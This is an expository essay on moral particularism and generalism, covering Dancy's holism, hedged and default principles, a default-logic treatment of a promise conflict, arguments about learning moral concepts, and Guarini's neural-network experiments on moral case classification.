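Dancy has conceded that there may be a few invariant reasons, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. He adds that they would be invariant because of their particular content, not because reasons have to be invariant. Cullity defends a mixed view of this kind, *weak particularism*, in his contribution to Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). On this view, some features vary in how they count and others do not.

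Since about 2000, Dancy has relied less on moral examples and more on a comparison with non-moral reasons. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I know that I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Similarly, a metaphor can improve one poem and spoil another. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should work differently from all others. Berker doubts that reasons for belief are so clearly holistic. One could say that the red appearance still supports "it is red", while my knowledge of the drug supports "it is blue" more strongly. It is also hard to think of a case in which whatever gives us reason to believe that one and two make three would be a reason to believe the opposite. Cullity points out that weak particularists cannot use Dancy's argument,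 since a holism that covers every reason would leave no room for the invariant reasons they accept.

### Enablers, disablers and intensifiers

Dancy rejects the suggestion that Ann's real reason is that she *freely* promised. He distinguishes the fact that is a reason from other facts that affect whether it is one, or how strong it is:

- An *enabler* makes it the case that another fact is a reason. Ann's reason for driving Ben is that she promised. That nobody forced her to promise is not a further reason to drive him, but without it the promise would not be a reason either.
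- A *disabler* makes it the case that another fact is not a reason. Ben's threat does this to Ann's promise.
- An *intensifier* makes a reason stronger. If a woman is in trouble, that is a reason for me to help her, and the reason may be stronger if I am the only other person around.

An *attenuator* weakens a reason. Berker adds *flippers*, which turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. If Dancy is right about Tyler, the cruelty of Tyler's act is a flipper.

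The distinction fits the way people act for reasons. When Carl drives Ben because he promised to, he need not have in mind that nobody threatened him, yet he seems to respond to the whole of the right reason. If the reason included every condition that had to be in place, hardly anyone would act for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a similar worry, that such large sets of facts would seldom recur.

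Dancy also argues that once we start adding enablers to the reason, we may not be able to stop before it includes nearly every non-normative fact about the act. In his handout, Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four candidates in any of Dancy's examples.

Even if the distinction is sound, people who believe in normative laws can accept it too. In *Explaining Right and Wrong*, Ferrari (2008) holds that every moral theory should make room for enablers and disablers, and also defends irreducible normative laws.

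### Holism with principles

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who also wrote the encyclopedia article, reject Dancy's second premise. Consider this principle:

> The fact that you promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless somebody obtained the promise by fraud or force.

According to this principle, the same fact is a reason in Ann's original case and no reason in the case with the threat, as holism requires. But the principle has no exceptions, and it determines in advance when a promise counts as a reason. So reasons can be holistic while a principle governs how they vary. Kant, who believed in moral principles, arguably held a view of this kind. For him, the fact that an act would make somebody happy counts in its favour only when both the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative.

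Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, meaning free to vary from case to case, a principle that happened to fit all the variation would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what explains the principle, not on whether reasons are holistic. Suppose being good just is being a pleasure that is not malicious. Then pleasure counts as a reason in some cases and not in others, but a principle can fit this variation because of what goodness is, not by accident.

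Fogal and Risberg made much the same complaint against Berker, that his summaries would hold only by a kind of miracle. Someone who believes in explanatory laws can simply reply to Dancy that the law explains why promises stop counting wherever there is fraud or force. A defender of summaries needs another explanation. But in either case, holism alone does not give Dancy the argument he wanted against principles. He also needs the claim that nobody could codify the conditions under which features count.

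### When exceptions stop forming a principle

The principle about promises has two exceptions, fraud and force, and these may have exceptions of their own. Armies used to release captured soldiers who promised not to fight again, and expected them to keep that promise even though they had made it as prisoners. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual in ethics.

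One way to handle all the exceptions at once is to say that having promised to do something is a reason to do it "unless something disables that reason". This can't be wrong, because the added clause excuses every failure. But with the same clause, it is equally true that an act's taking place on a Saturday is a reason to do it, since something always disables that reason. We therefore can't use a principle with this clause to work out whether there is a reason to act in any particular case.

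We could instead list each exceptional promise by name, but the list would give no guidance about a promise that nobody had yet considered. Replacing the names with complete descriptions of every possible case would not help either. Supervenience guarantees that there are necessary truths of this sort, but particularists and their opponents generally agree that such truths are too long and too full of irrelevant details to count as principles.

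Length alone is a poor test, however. In cases of both fraud and force, the person did not knowingly and freely take on the obligation. Someone who understands this can work out that a promise made under hypnosis does not count either, although the principle does not mention hypnosis. If forty exceptions had nothing in common, knowing all of them would not help with the forty-first. It therefore seems best to say that exceptions stop belonging to a principle when they no longer help with cases they do not mention.

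Particularists still have a serious reply to this test. We may need moral judgment to tell what counts as "force". A robber's threat counts, while an employer's refusal to pay more usually does not, perhaps because the robber has no *right* to do what he threatens. If so, we can still state the principle in a sentence, but its condition uses a normative notion. Particularists can then deny that any finite principle starts from purely non-normative facts.

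### Can we state in finite form how reasons combine?

Berker states the particularists' claim about codification more precisely. He attributes to them a picture with three levels. The non-normative facts about each available act give rise to reasons, each with a direction (for or against) and a weight, and these reasons determine which acts are right and which are wrong. The *combinatorial function* maps the directions and weights of all the reasons in a situation to the rightness or wrongness of each available act.

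If reasons settle what is right, there must be such a function, even if they combine differently in different situations. Particularists deny that it is *additive*, that is, that we could compute it by adding the weights of the reasons for each act, subtracting the weights of those against it, and comparing the totals. Berker takes them to make a stronger claim, which he calls *non-combinatorialism*, that the combinatorial function is "not finitely expressible", so no finite formula of any kind describes it.

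The claim that no finite formula captures morality is coherent. We could arrange all finite formulas in one numbered sequence, but no such sequence can contain every function from the whole numbers to the two answers "right" and "wrong". So most of these functions have no finite formula, though this doesn't show that morality's function is one of them. The claim is also strong, because it rules out even a formula that fills a million pages.

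Berker thinks particularists cannot accept both holism and non-combinatorialism, because the two together leave them with no coherent idea of what a reason is. He considers several accounts of what it means for a feature to be a reason for an act.

One account of what it means for a feature to be a reason for an act is that the act would be right if the feature were the only morally relevant one. But that would be true in every situation, so the feature would always be a reason, which contradicts holism. Another account is that taking the feature away would make the act less right. For a holist, though, taking one feature away can change how all the others count. Dancy imagines doing something for a friend, where the friendship is a reason to do it, although doing the same for someone who was not a friend might have been even better.

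Particularists prefer to say that a reason counts in favour of an act, or contributes to its being right. Berker replies that this makes sense only if reasons combine in a suitable way. Let r₁ and r₂ stand for the weights of two reasons, with negative numbers for reasons against the act, and compare two ways of calculating the total:

t = r₁ + r₂

t″ = r₁² + r₂

Suppose that staying in bed would break Ann's promise, with a weight of −3, and would let her rest, with a weight of +1. The first formula gives a total of −2. The second gives 10, because squaring turns −3 into +9. The broken promise then strengthens the case for staying in bed, so it is hard to see how it counts against staying. Berker calls a function *quasi-additive* if each reason always moves the total in its own direction. The second formula would be quasi-additive if it cubed r₁ instead of squaring it. Berker asks how particularists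 could know that the function is quasi-additive if they think that no finite formula describes it.

He makes the same point with forces, which Ross had used to explain his prima facie duties. If the pull of one body on another could vanish or reverse depending on what other bodies were nearby, and there were no formula for combining the separate pulls, we would no longer know what it meant to say that one body exerted a particular force on another.

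Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that particularists don't need to know the whole function. Perhaps reasons add up in some situations, while in others we have to double the weight of every reason against an act before adding. Each reason then always makes a difference in its own direction, even if no finite formula specifies which method applies when. This example shows that holism and non-combinatorialism are compatible with a coherent notion of a reason. Berker can still ask for evidence that reasons do behave this way, but past cases provide some. Lechler suggests that particularists could argue inductively from the fact that reasons have behaved this way in every case they have considered.

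Dancy makes his view harder to defend by claiming that a second reason for an act can weaken the overall case for it. Lechler shows how this could happen without any reason for the act counting against it. Suppose we are choosing between two bars, and the live band at one plays badly. We then learn that it plays folk music, which we don't much like. That is another reason not to go, but it also attenuates the first reason, because we mind bad playing less in folk music. Overall, we are less put off than before.

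Berker suggests that particularists should stop talking about separate reasons and say instead that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. That view would avoid his objection, but particularists could then no longer use Dancy's argument, which is about how reasons work.

### Principles that leave room for judgment

Several philosophers look for a position between a complete formula and no principles at all. Ross accepts exceptionless principles about what is pro tanto wrong and leaves conflicts to judgment. Berker finds it plausible that, for Ross, the weights of reasons can be added together, but no general rule determines how much a reason weighs in a given case. On this reading, we need judgment to weigh the promise against the neighbour's injury, but not to tell whether the promise counts at all.

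Richard Holton proposes that moral principles contain an implicit clause, "that's it". "Lying is wrong" then means that if an act is a lie *and that's it*, the act is wrong. The clause holds when, given the facts, no other moral principle supersedes this one. Holton also holds that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all, so nobody could write down a complete list.

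Väyrynen defends *hedged* principles, which permit exceptions but are not empty. A hedged principle refers to whatever makes a feature matter. If promises matter because people freely commit themselves by making them, a promise made under threat is an exception because the person did not commit freely. Someone can therefore understand the principle without learning a list of its exceptions. The proposal depends on whether we can say what makes a feature matter without already knowing which cases are exceptions.

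Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat "lying is wrong" as a *defeasible generalization*, meaning that lying is wrong under privileged or normal conditions. Some of their examples are generics such as "tigers have stripes". Conditions may be abnormal because a murderer is at the door asking where your friend is, or because you are playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. In the game, the usual objection to lying doesn't apply, so nothing needs to outweigh it. Like Väyrynen, Lance and Little need an independent account of when conditions are normal. Otherwise "under normal conditions" would only mean "when lying is wrong".

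Dancy himself allows that some features have a *default* status. When pain is not bad, something must explain why, but when it is bad, no further explanation is needed. This helps answer another objection from McKeever and Ridge, that particularism "flattens the moral landscape" by treating different kinds of reasons as if they were alike. If any feature could matter in some context, pain might seem no more important in itself than the colour of somebody's shoelaces. *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (Hicks 2014) also rejects the objection.

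### A conflict worked out in default logic

John Horty has developed a formal theory of reasons as *default rules*, which say what follows from a fact unless something interferes. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, who want machine agents to follow such rules, set out the version in which the ranking of the rules is fixed. It handles Ann's conflict as follows. The background facts are that she promised Ben a lift, that her neighbour is injured, and that she cannot drive both of them. There are two rules:

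- *Promise rule:* if Ann promised Ben a lift, she drives Ben.
- *Hospital rule:* if the neighbour is injured, she drives the neighbour.

The hospital rule ranks higher. A *scenario* is any selection from the rules, and the theory tests each scenario to see whether a good reasoner could settle on it. A rule is *binding* in a scenario if it meets three conditions:

- The "if" part of the rule follows from the background facts together with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario. The scenario then *triggers* the rule.
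- The same facts and conclusions do not imply that the rule's own conclusion is false.
- No higher-ranked rule that the scenario triggers *defeats* it. A higher-ranked rule does this if its conclusion and the background facts together contradict the lower rule's conclusion.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. With two rules there are four scenarios to check:

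| Scenario | Binding rules | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Hospital rule | No |
| Promise rule only | None | No |
| Hospital rule only | Hospital rule | Yes |
| Both rules | None | No |

The background facts trigger both rules in every scenario. If Ann selects neither rule, nothing blocks the hospital rule, so it is binding and she should have selected it. If she selects only the promise rule, the hospital rule defeats it. But the hospital rule is not binding either, because driving Ben implies that she does not drive the neighbour. If she selects both rules, she contradicts the fact that she cannot drive both people, and a contradiction implies that every conclusion is false. The only stable scenario is the one in which she selects just the hospital rule, so Ann ought to drive her neighbour to hospital.

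If the neighbour were not injured, the only proper scenario would contain the promise rule, and it would follow that Ann ought to drive Ben. So learning one more fact can remove a conclusion, whereas a deductively valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added. If neither rule ranked higher, there would be two proper scenarios, each containing one of the rules. We could then say either that Ann ought to do each of the two things, although she cannot do both, or only that she ought to do one or the other.

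A particularist will ask where the ranking comes from. Helping someone with a broken leg outranks giving a lift to the station, but helping someone with a scratched knee doesn't, so we would need either finer rules or a ranking that depends on the case. In this version, a higher-ranked rule also defeats any number of lower-ranked ones that favour the same act, whereas several small reasons can sometimes outweigh a large one. Ben's threat raises another problem, because Ann did promise and so the promise rule would still apply. We could rewrite its condition as "Ann freely promised", or allow some rules to exclude others, as Horty does in his fuller theory.

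Reasons can be holistic and not simply add up even if morality has only finitely many rules. A system with exclusion can let the same fact count in one case and not in another, and it reaches its verdicts without adding up weights, yet we can still write the whole system down. So particularists can't show that morality is impossible to state in finitely many rules just by showing that reasons behave in these ways.

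### Truth, knowledge and decision

Particularists may make claims about different things. Particularism about *truth* is the view that there are no true moral principles, or too few to cover all the moral facts. Most of Dancy's argument from holism concerns this view.

Particularism about *knowledge* says that people can know what is right without relying on principles. John McDowell compares a good person's moral knowledge to perception, in which one sees what a situation calls for. McKeever and Ridge point out that someone can also just hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. They argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless reasons, enablers and disablers followed a finite pattern that the person at least implicitly grasps. Leibowitz replied in later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that moral wisdom may be a wide-ranging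 skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. If so, a person's success so far does not show that she grasps a pattern covering every case.

Particularism about *decision* is the view that principles should not guide our decisions. David McNaughton calls them "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", because people who rely on principles force complicated situations into familiar categories. McKeever and Ridge reply that a principle adopted in advance protects us from *special pleading*, where we persuade ourselves that our own case is different. Dancy's remedy for special pleading is to look again at the case as hard as one can. This is good advice, but people who deceive themselves have often looked hard too. Brad Hooker adds that others can rely on us more easily if we follow rules. Part of this disagreement is empirical, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research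 from other fields in which rules often did better than expert judgment.

Someone can accept one of these views and reject the others. A utilitarian believes that a moral principle is true without exception but may advise people not to use it. A judge might apply rules strictly because they make her decisions predictable, even though she doubts that any of them is true without exception.

Whether principles explain anything is a separate question from whether they are true or whether people use them. Berker believes that his argument leaves room for true, exceptionless principles, but he denies that they help to make acts right or wrong. Ferrari's laws do explain moral facts, and they could do so even if nobody knew them or used them to make decisions. Conversely, a person could learn a principle and decide every case by it, and the principle might still only summarize which acts are right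 or wrong without explaining why.

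## Whether a moral concept can be learned without a principle

Children learn to tell right from wrong through a limited number of examples, and then judge acts that nobody has discussed with them. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that particularists cannot explain this. Nate Jackson (2016), who is sympathetic to particularism and looks for an answer in John Dewey's philosophy of education, grants that an inability to make sense of moral education would be a serious objection to the view.

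The 2000 paper opens with an example of how much our verdicts depend on non-normative information. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. If we later hear that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. The argument about learning then goes roughly like this:

1. People have finite minds and learn the word "right" from finitely many cases.
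2. Afterwards they can apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that right acts have something non-normative in common, which learners latch on to.
4. A statement of what right acts have in common is a moral principle.
5. So morality has principles, even if nobody can state them.

Tsu (2012) defends particularists against this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. He calls Jackson, Pettit and Smith "the Canberrans" because all three worked in Canberra.

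The third step seems to conflict with an observation of Wittgenstein's. He thought that tennis, baseball and board games have nothing in common except that they are all games. One game may share a feature with a second, and the second may share a different feature with a third, even though no feature is common to all three. Wittgenstein called these overlapping similarities "family resemblances". If "right" works like "game", right acts need not share any natural property.

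The Canberrans reply that all four games still share the property of having F1, F2 or F3. Tsu thinks that a charitable reader can tell this property apart from that of being one of the four games, although the reply may look like a trick because any four things share a property of the second kind. Someone who has grasped "having F1, F2 or F3" can apply it to a fifth game, whereas "being the first, second, third or fourth game" is a list that can't be extended to new cases.

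Tsu is less satisfied with the evidence that such a property exists. Jay Garfield has objected that minds like ours could learn a common pattern only if it were short and clear. Yet hardly anyone has tried to state what all games have in common, and the Canberrans do not try either. They can reply that we grasp more than we can put into words, and that our success with new cases proves it. Tsu answers that they must then explain how we grasp something so complicated.

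The word "correctly" in the second step also matters. Tsu mentions, but does not rely on, research in experimental philosophy that might suggest that people have only an incoherent mix of moral dispositions. People with similar upbringings might merely agree with each other about new cases. Their agreement would also need an explanation, but the explanation could be a pattern in human judgments, which the moral facts might not follow.

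### Shapelessness

John McDowell suggested in 1981 that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-evaluative terms, a view known as the *shapelessness thesis*. A tactful person, for example, may keep quiet, make a joke, tell a small lie or say something blunt. Someone who cares about other people's feelings can see what these responses have in common and recognize another one. According to McDowell, a person who lacked this outlook might be unable to apply the word to new cases, however many examples we described to him.

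McDowell's suggestion answers the Canberrans only if we read it in a strong sense, because only then does it conflict with the third step of the argument. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes two readings. On the weaker one, no non-evaluative pattern is part of the *meaning* of "wrong". A utilitarian can accept this, since he can regard his principle as a substantive moral truth and not as a definition. On the stronger reading, no non-evaluative similarity unites all actual and possible wrong acts, whether or not it is part of the word's meaning.

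Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong thesis in the literature. Supervenience is compatible with shapelessness but gives no reason to believe in it, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the idea. Showing that a pattern is too complicated to state would not establish the thesis either, because the thesis says that there is no pattern. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know, and he replies that it also may not be.

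He also doubts that shapelessness would tell us much about value in particular. Creatures with very different bodies might all feel pain, and their physical states might have nothing in common except the role those states play in the creatures' lives. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give a more everyday example. Tin openers are physical objects, but a category that contains all of them and nothing else would be no use in physics.

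People can still learn a concept that is shapeless at the level of physics. They learn what tin openers are, for example, by attending to what the objects are for. But this gives particularists only limited support, because "anything made for opening tins is a tin opener" is a generalization. Likewise, if wrong acts have a pattern that only people with a moral outlook can see, those people might state it as a general principle, such as that cruel acts are wrong. This would not be a *bridge* principle, because "cruel" is already an evaluative word. McDowell's reply therefore works best against principles that start from purely non-normative features, and does little to show that moral learners can do without generalizations altogether.

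If moral facts supervene on non-normative ones, then whenever a correct judge gives two cases different verdicts, the cases also differ in some non-normative way. The Canberrans may think that this is already a pattern. Whether it is depends on how much we require of a pattern, which a small calculation helps to make precise.

### Counting the possible rules

If only ten yes-or-no features of an act ever mattered morally, such as whether it breaks a promise or causes pain, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. A *verdict function* assigns "wrong" or "not wrong" to every case. Since each case can receive either verdict, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ verdict functions, a number with 309 digits.

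Supervenience guarantees that one of these functions is correct, because two cases with the same ten features cannot differ in whether they are wrong. But it does not favour any function over the others, and most of them are as irregular as the results of 1,024 coin tosses. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so at most about one function in 17 million has a description that short. Describing any of the others takes at least 1,000 digits, which is nearly as many as listing all 1,024 verdicts.

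If someone learns the correct verdicts on 100 of the cases, 2⁹²⁴ functions fit everything she has learned. For any case she has not seen, exactly half of these functions give the verdict "wrong". Even after she has learned 1,023 cases, two functions remain, and they disagree about the last case. Without some reason to prefer one function to another, she cannot infer anything about a new case from past verdicts.

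A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, something that makes her favour some generalizations over others that fit the same data. One possible bias is to consider only additive rules. An additive rule gives each feature a weight and counts an act as wrong if the weights of the features present add up to more than a threshold. The learner then has to find 11 numbers, ten weights and one threshold. By a standard counting argument, fewer than 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ verdict functions come from additive rules, so a modest number of well-chosen cases can exclude nearly all the incorrect ones.

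Some simple moral patterns are not additive. Suppose it is wrong for a doctor to tell a patient her diagnosis when she doesn't want to know, and wrong to keep quiet when she does. An additive rule would give a weight *a* to telling and a weight *b* to her wanting to know, and an act would be wrong when the weights that apply add up to more than a threshold *c*. Telling her when she doesn't want to know is wrong, so *a* is greater than *c*. Keeping quiet when she wants to know is wrong, so *b* is greater than *c*. Keeping quiet when she doesn't want to know is not wrong, so *c* cannot be negative. Then *a* + *b* is also greater than *c*, so telling a patient who wants to know would be wrong, which is absurd.

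One more term solves the problem. Let *t* be 1 if the doctor tells and 0 if not, and let *w* be 1 if the patient wants to know and 0 if not. The act is wrong when

*t* + *w* − 2*tw* > 0

The product *tw* is a *pairwise interaction*, which makes a difference only when both features are present. Ten features form 45 pairs, so a rule with all the pairwise interactions has 56 parameters. This is far fewer than 1,024, yet the rule already allows a feature to count in opposite directions in different cases, as holists require. We need 1,024 parameters only if we allow interactions among any number of features, up to all ten at once, and the rule can then reproduce any table of verdicts.

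*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to show how quickly interactions make a choice harder. If each ingredient has a fixed taste value, a customer can consider the ingredients one at a time and take the good ones. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, each delicious alone, may be disgusting together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad has to compare all the combinations. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 of them, which would take about 34 years at one salad a second. The task would be harder still for a customer who couldn't tell how a combination would taste and had to learn each one from experience.

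How many parameters a rule needs also depends on how we describe the cases. If "the doctor does what the patient wants" were one of the ten features, the rule about telling would be additive. Similarly, a shapeless moral concept might have a very simple rule in evaluative vocabulary but an unmanageably long one in any other.

Suppose a learner sees 100 cases and then judges the other 924 correctly. A complete description of her, together with her 100 lessons, determines all 1,024 verdicts. This shows little when there are only ten features, since a description of a human being is much longer than the table of verdicts. But real situations can vary without limit. The Canberrans are partly right, because if a finite learner could judge every real situation correctly, the description of her and her lessons would be a finite specification of morality.

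However, this specification would include everything that makes her judge new cases as she does, and in a human being this may include sympathy, resentment and much else. McDowell could say that the "evaluative outlook" he describes is this inductive bias. A creature without it might learn the same 100 verdicts perfectly and then judge the next case quite differently. Since nobody judges every case correctly, our success shows only that the moral truth is close to the verdicts our bias leads us to in the kinds of cases we judge well.

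### Learning from prototypes

Jonathan Dancy answers the Canberrans in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He holds that we could learn moral concepts from similarities that a particularist can accept as well as a generalist. One model comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people sort things by their likeness to typical examples, or *prototypes*. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and we may recognize a new bird because it is more like a robin than like a typical fish. Similarly, somebody could call an act wrong because it resembles a typical betrayal, without applying any definition of wrongness. Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks, computer programs that adjust themselves in response to examples, might show how we could learn this way without moral rules.

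How much learning from prototypes differs from learning a principle depends on the number of prototypes and on what makes two cases similar. In the ten-feature example, a learner might have one prototype of a wrong act and one of an innocent act, and measure similarity by the number of matching features. Features on which the prototypes agree then make no difference, and the learner classifies each act by which prototype it matches on more of the remaining features. This learner therefore follows an additive rule that gives all the relevant features equal weight.

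More prototypes allow more complicated patterns. With two prototypes of wrong conduct and two of innocent conduct, a learner could master the example of the doctor. If every possible case is a prototype, the result is again a list of cases. Between these extremes, anybody who wrote down the prototypes and the measure of similarity would have a general rule leading from features to verdicts.

Dancy can object that no fixed measure captures moral similarity, because the features that make two acts alike in one context may be irrelevant in another. If so, the learner's skill is knowing which similarities matter, and appealing to prototypes does not explain how she acquired that skill.

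### From old cases directly to new ones

In *Moral Particularism and Transduction* (2005), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that a person can be justified in making a particular moral judgment without first accepting an exceptionless principle, even a tacit one that she could not put into words. He supports this with results from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can infer from data.

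In this theory, an *inductive* learner infers a general rule from the old cases and then applies it to the new ones. A *transductive* learner goes directly from the old cases to verdicts on the particular new cases she faces. She can use information about which new cases have come up, whereas an inductive learner ignores that information when she settles on her rule.

Inductive and transductive learners can reach different verdicts from the same known cases. Suppose a number from 0 to 10 measures how much harm an act does, and the learner knows that an act with a score of 1 was permissible and one with a score of 9 was wrong. An inductive learner might draw the line halfway, at 5, and so judge an act with a score of 6 to be wrong. Now suppose the new cases have scores of 2, 3, 4.5, 6 and 8.5. A transductive learner might assume that the verdict changes at the widest gap between neighbouring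 cases. That gap lies between 6 and 8.5, so she judges the act with a score of 6 to be permissible. She doesn't have to decide about a score of 7, because no such case came up.

According to Harman, learning theory shows that this sort of direct inference can be more effective than generalizing first, and can therefore be reasonable. He extends the point to moral judgment, though he thinks it is a difficult empirical question whether people ever reason this way.

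If he is right, she could judge new cases without having accepted a principle. But transduction also needs an inductive bias. In the example, the learner assumes that verdicts change at gaps. This assumption is about how to draw inferences, and someone could hold it without any view about what makes acts wrong.

Transduction also has the odd consequence that the moral verdict on an act can depend on which other new cases the learner is given. If the new cases had scores of 6, 7 and 8, the widest gap would lie between 1 and 6, and the same learner would judge the act with a score of 6 to be wrong. Yet if the score records everything that matters, supervenience implies that one of its two verdicts on a score of 6 is false. Harman's conclusion concerns justification, so he can accept that a reasonable method sometimes gives a false verdict. But then his argument supports particularism only about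 moral knowledge, and gives no reason to think that the moral truth itself lacks principles.

### Guarini's networks

Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks in a series of experiments beginning in the mid-2000s, some of which he reported in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. His networks were tiny compared with today's language models, but he designed them specifically to address the philosophers' dispute.

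The Moral Case Classifier had eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. Each unit holds a number, and adjustable weights on the connections determine how the numbers in some units affect those in others. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions drew on six motives and eight consequences. Guarini entered each case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", then "kills". After each phrase, the program copied the hidden values to the context units, which served as a working memory by feeding them back at the next step. The correct output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

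Guarini compared two ways of training networks. In *straight training*, the target output stayed at zero until the description was complete. In *subcase training*, the network also had to classify the case while the description was still coming in. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks learned only with it. In the later experiments, he used subcase training on 59 cases and tested the network on 267 others.

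Some of the cases came from a debate about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself, which some describe as allowing him to die. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing somebody to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set contained four cases of each kind, and the network classified all 33 test cases of each kind consistently with them.

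He then tested how each phrase contributed. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, although he had never directly trained it on that case. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible. Guarini concluded that killing counted towards impermissibility and freedom from the burden towards permissibility, and that killing outweighed freedom when both were present. He calls such a tendency a *contributory standard*. Like one of Ross's pro tanto principles, it fixes the direction in which a feature counts, but the amount may vary from case to case.

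The hidden units provided further evidence. Their 24 values for each case define a point in 24-dimensional space, and Guarini used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points vary most. The direction of greatest variation separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people tended to move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering tended to move it towards the permissible end.

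Guarini was surprised that the network classified a case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, even though the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a measure of distance that allows for how widely each group spreads. According to Guarini, both sets of weights keep the directions of the two features, but freedom outweighs killing among the hidden units, and the reverse is true at the output. He suggests that people, too, may classify two cases differently while sensing that they are alike, and that arguments like Thomson's exploit this.

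This counts against a very strong form of holism, on which killing to escape a burden affects the verdict only as an indivisible whole. If that were so, it would be hard to explain why adding one feature shifted verdicts in a consistent direction. Guarini also argues that if features had no tendencies beyond the particular cases in which they occur, a learner would have to store each verdict separately, as a "massive lookup table", and could not judge a new case.

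He supports the same conclusion with an example about people. A man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can save themselves only by killing him. In a second version they have to wound him gravely, and in a third they only have to ask him to make an effort. The first case seems morally closer to the second than to the third. This makes sense if there is still a moral reason against killing him, even when the lives saved outweigh it. If saving lives cancelled the killing's moral significance, the first case would be as innocent as the third.

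Dancy does not hold the strongest forms of holism, and he allows that features have default tendencies. So the experiments narrow the difference between him and his opponents without settling the dispute. They are also weak evidence about morality. Guarini selected the motives and consequences, so the network never had to discover which features of a situation matter. He points out that the network could not detect that rape and slavery both violate a person's autonomy unless somebody supplied this feature and trained the network on examples. If the verdicts he supplied already followed contributory standards, any learner that reproduced them would appear to have such standards. Subcase training may also have encouraged the result, since it required the network to classify incomplete descriptions.

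Still, the network offers some help with Garfield's challenge. Through small adjustments to its weights, it picked up a general pattern that nobody had stated to it. Its small size did not force it to generalize. Even without the context units, it has 216 weights running from input to hidden units and from hidden units to output, more than three for each training case. It could presumably have fitted its 59 verdicts in many other ways that would have given different answers in the tests.

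### Moral skill without stated rules

Paul Churchland draws a different lesson from neural networks. In *Rules: The Basis of Morality…?*, he argues that moral competence does not consist in following rules. Chimpanzees punish a juvenile that steals food from an infant, although they have no language in which to state a rule. Churchland's Aunt Betty lost all her language in a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Basketball players could not recall the right rule out of 10,000 in time to act on it. Even a chess player who wanted to check every sequence of moves four turns ahead would have to consider about 650 billion.

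Churchland thinks skilled people instead have a trained brain that represents a situation by a pattern of activity across millions of neurons. He has long argued that networks of this kind learn to divide a space of possible patterns so that similar situations are represented by patterns that lie close together. On this view, a morally experienced person recognizes an act as unfair much as she recognizes a face.

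His examples are good evidence against the idea that people consult a list of sentences before they act. They are less useful against the Canberrans, who never said that learners could state the pattern. Aunt Betty also had language for most of her life before her stroke, so although her case shows that she could exercise her moral skill without stated rules, she may have needed them to acquire it.

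Churchland and Guarini agree that networks work by arranging cases in a space of similarities. Guarini finds that certain features regularly shift cases in one direction within that space. He calls these regularities *implicit* standards, which he says become explicit only when some further process extracts and represents them. Churchland's arguments concern explicit rules, so a brain could work exactly as he describes and still contain implicit standards. Whether it does would depend on how regular the arrangement is, which the evidence from animals and aphasia doesn't establish.

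### Rules too long for anyone to survey

Even if a trained network follows a rule, people may be unable to grasp it. Guarini calls a list of conditions *surveyable* if someone can use it as a premise in practical reasoning. He applies this test both to the conditions that determine whether a feature such as killing counts against an act at all and to those that determine how much it counts.

If only the second list is too long to survey, we can still use the standard that killing counts against an act, and leave its weight to judgment. The problem is worse if the first list is too long to survey, because we could then no longer say when the standard applies. In Guarini's terminology, there might still be a true contributory *principle* about killing, since some complete description of the conditions would exist, but no contributory *standard* that could guide anyone.

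Guarini also imagines a position between generalism and particularism. We might find a mathematical description of how moral cases are arranged, and discover that nobody could master this arrangement unless features had strong general tendencies. Yet we might be unable to list the exceptions to these tendencies in ordinary language. Moral learning would then depend on something general, as generalists hold, but nobody could write it down as a usable set of principles, as particularists hold. Guarini does not claim that his network establishes this.

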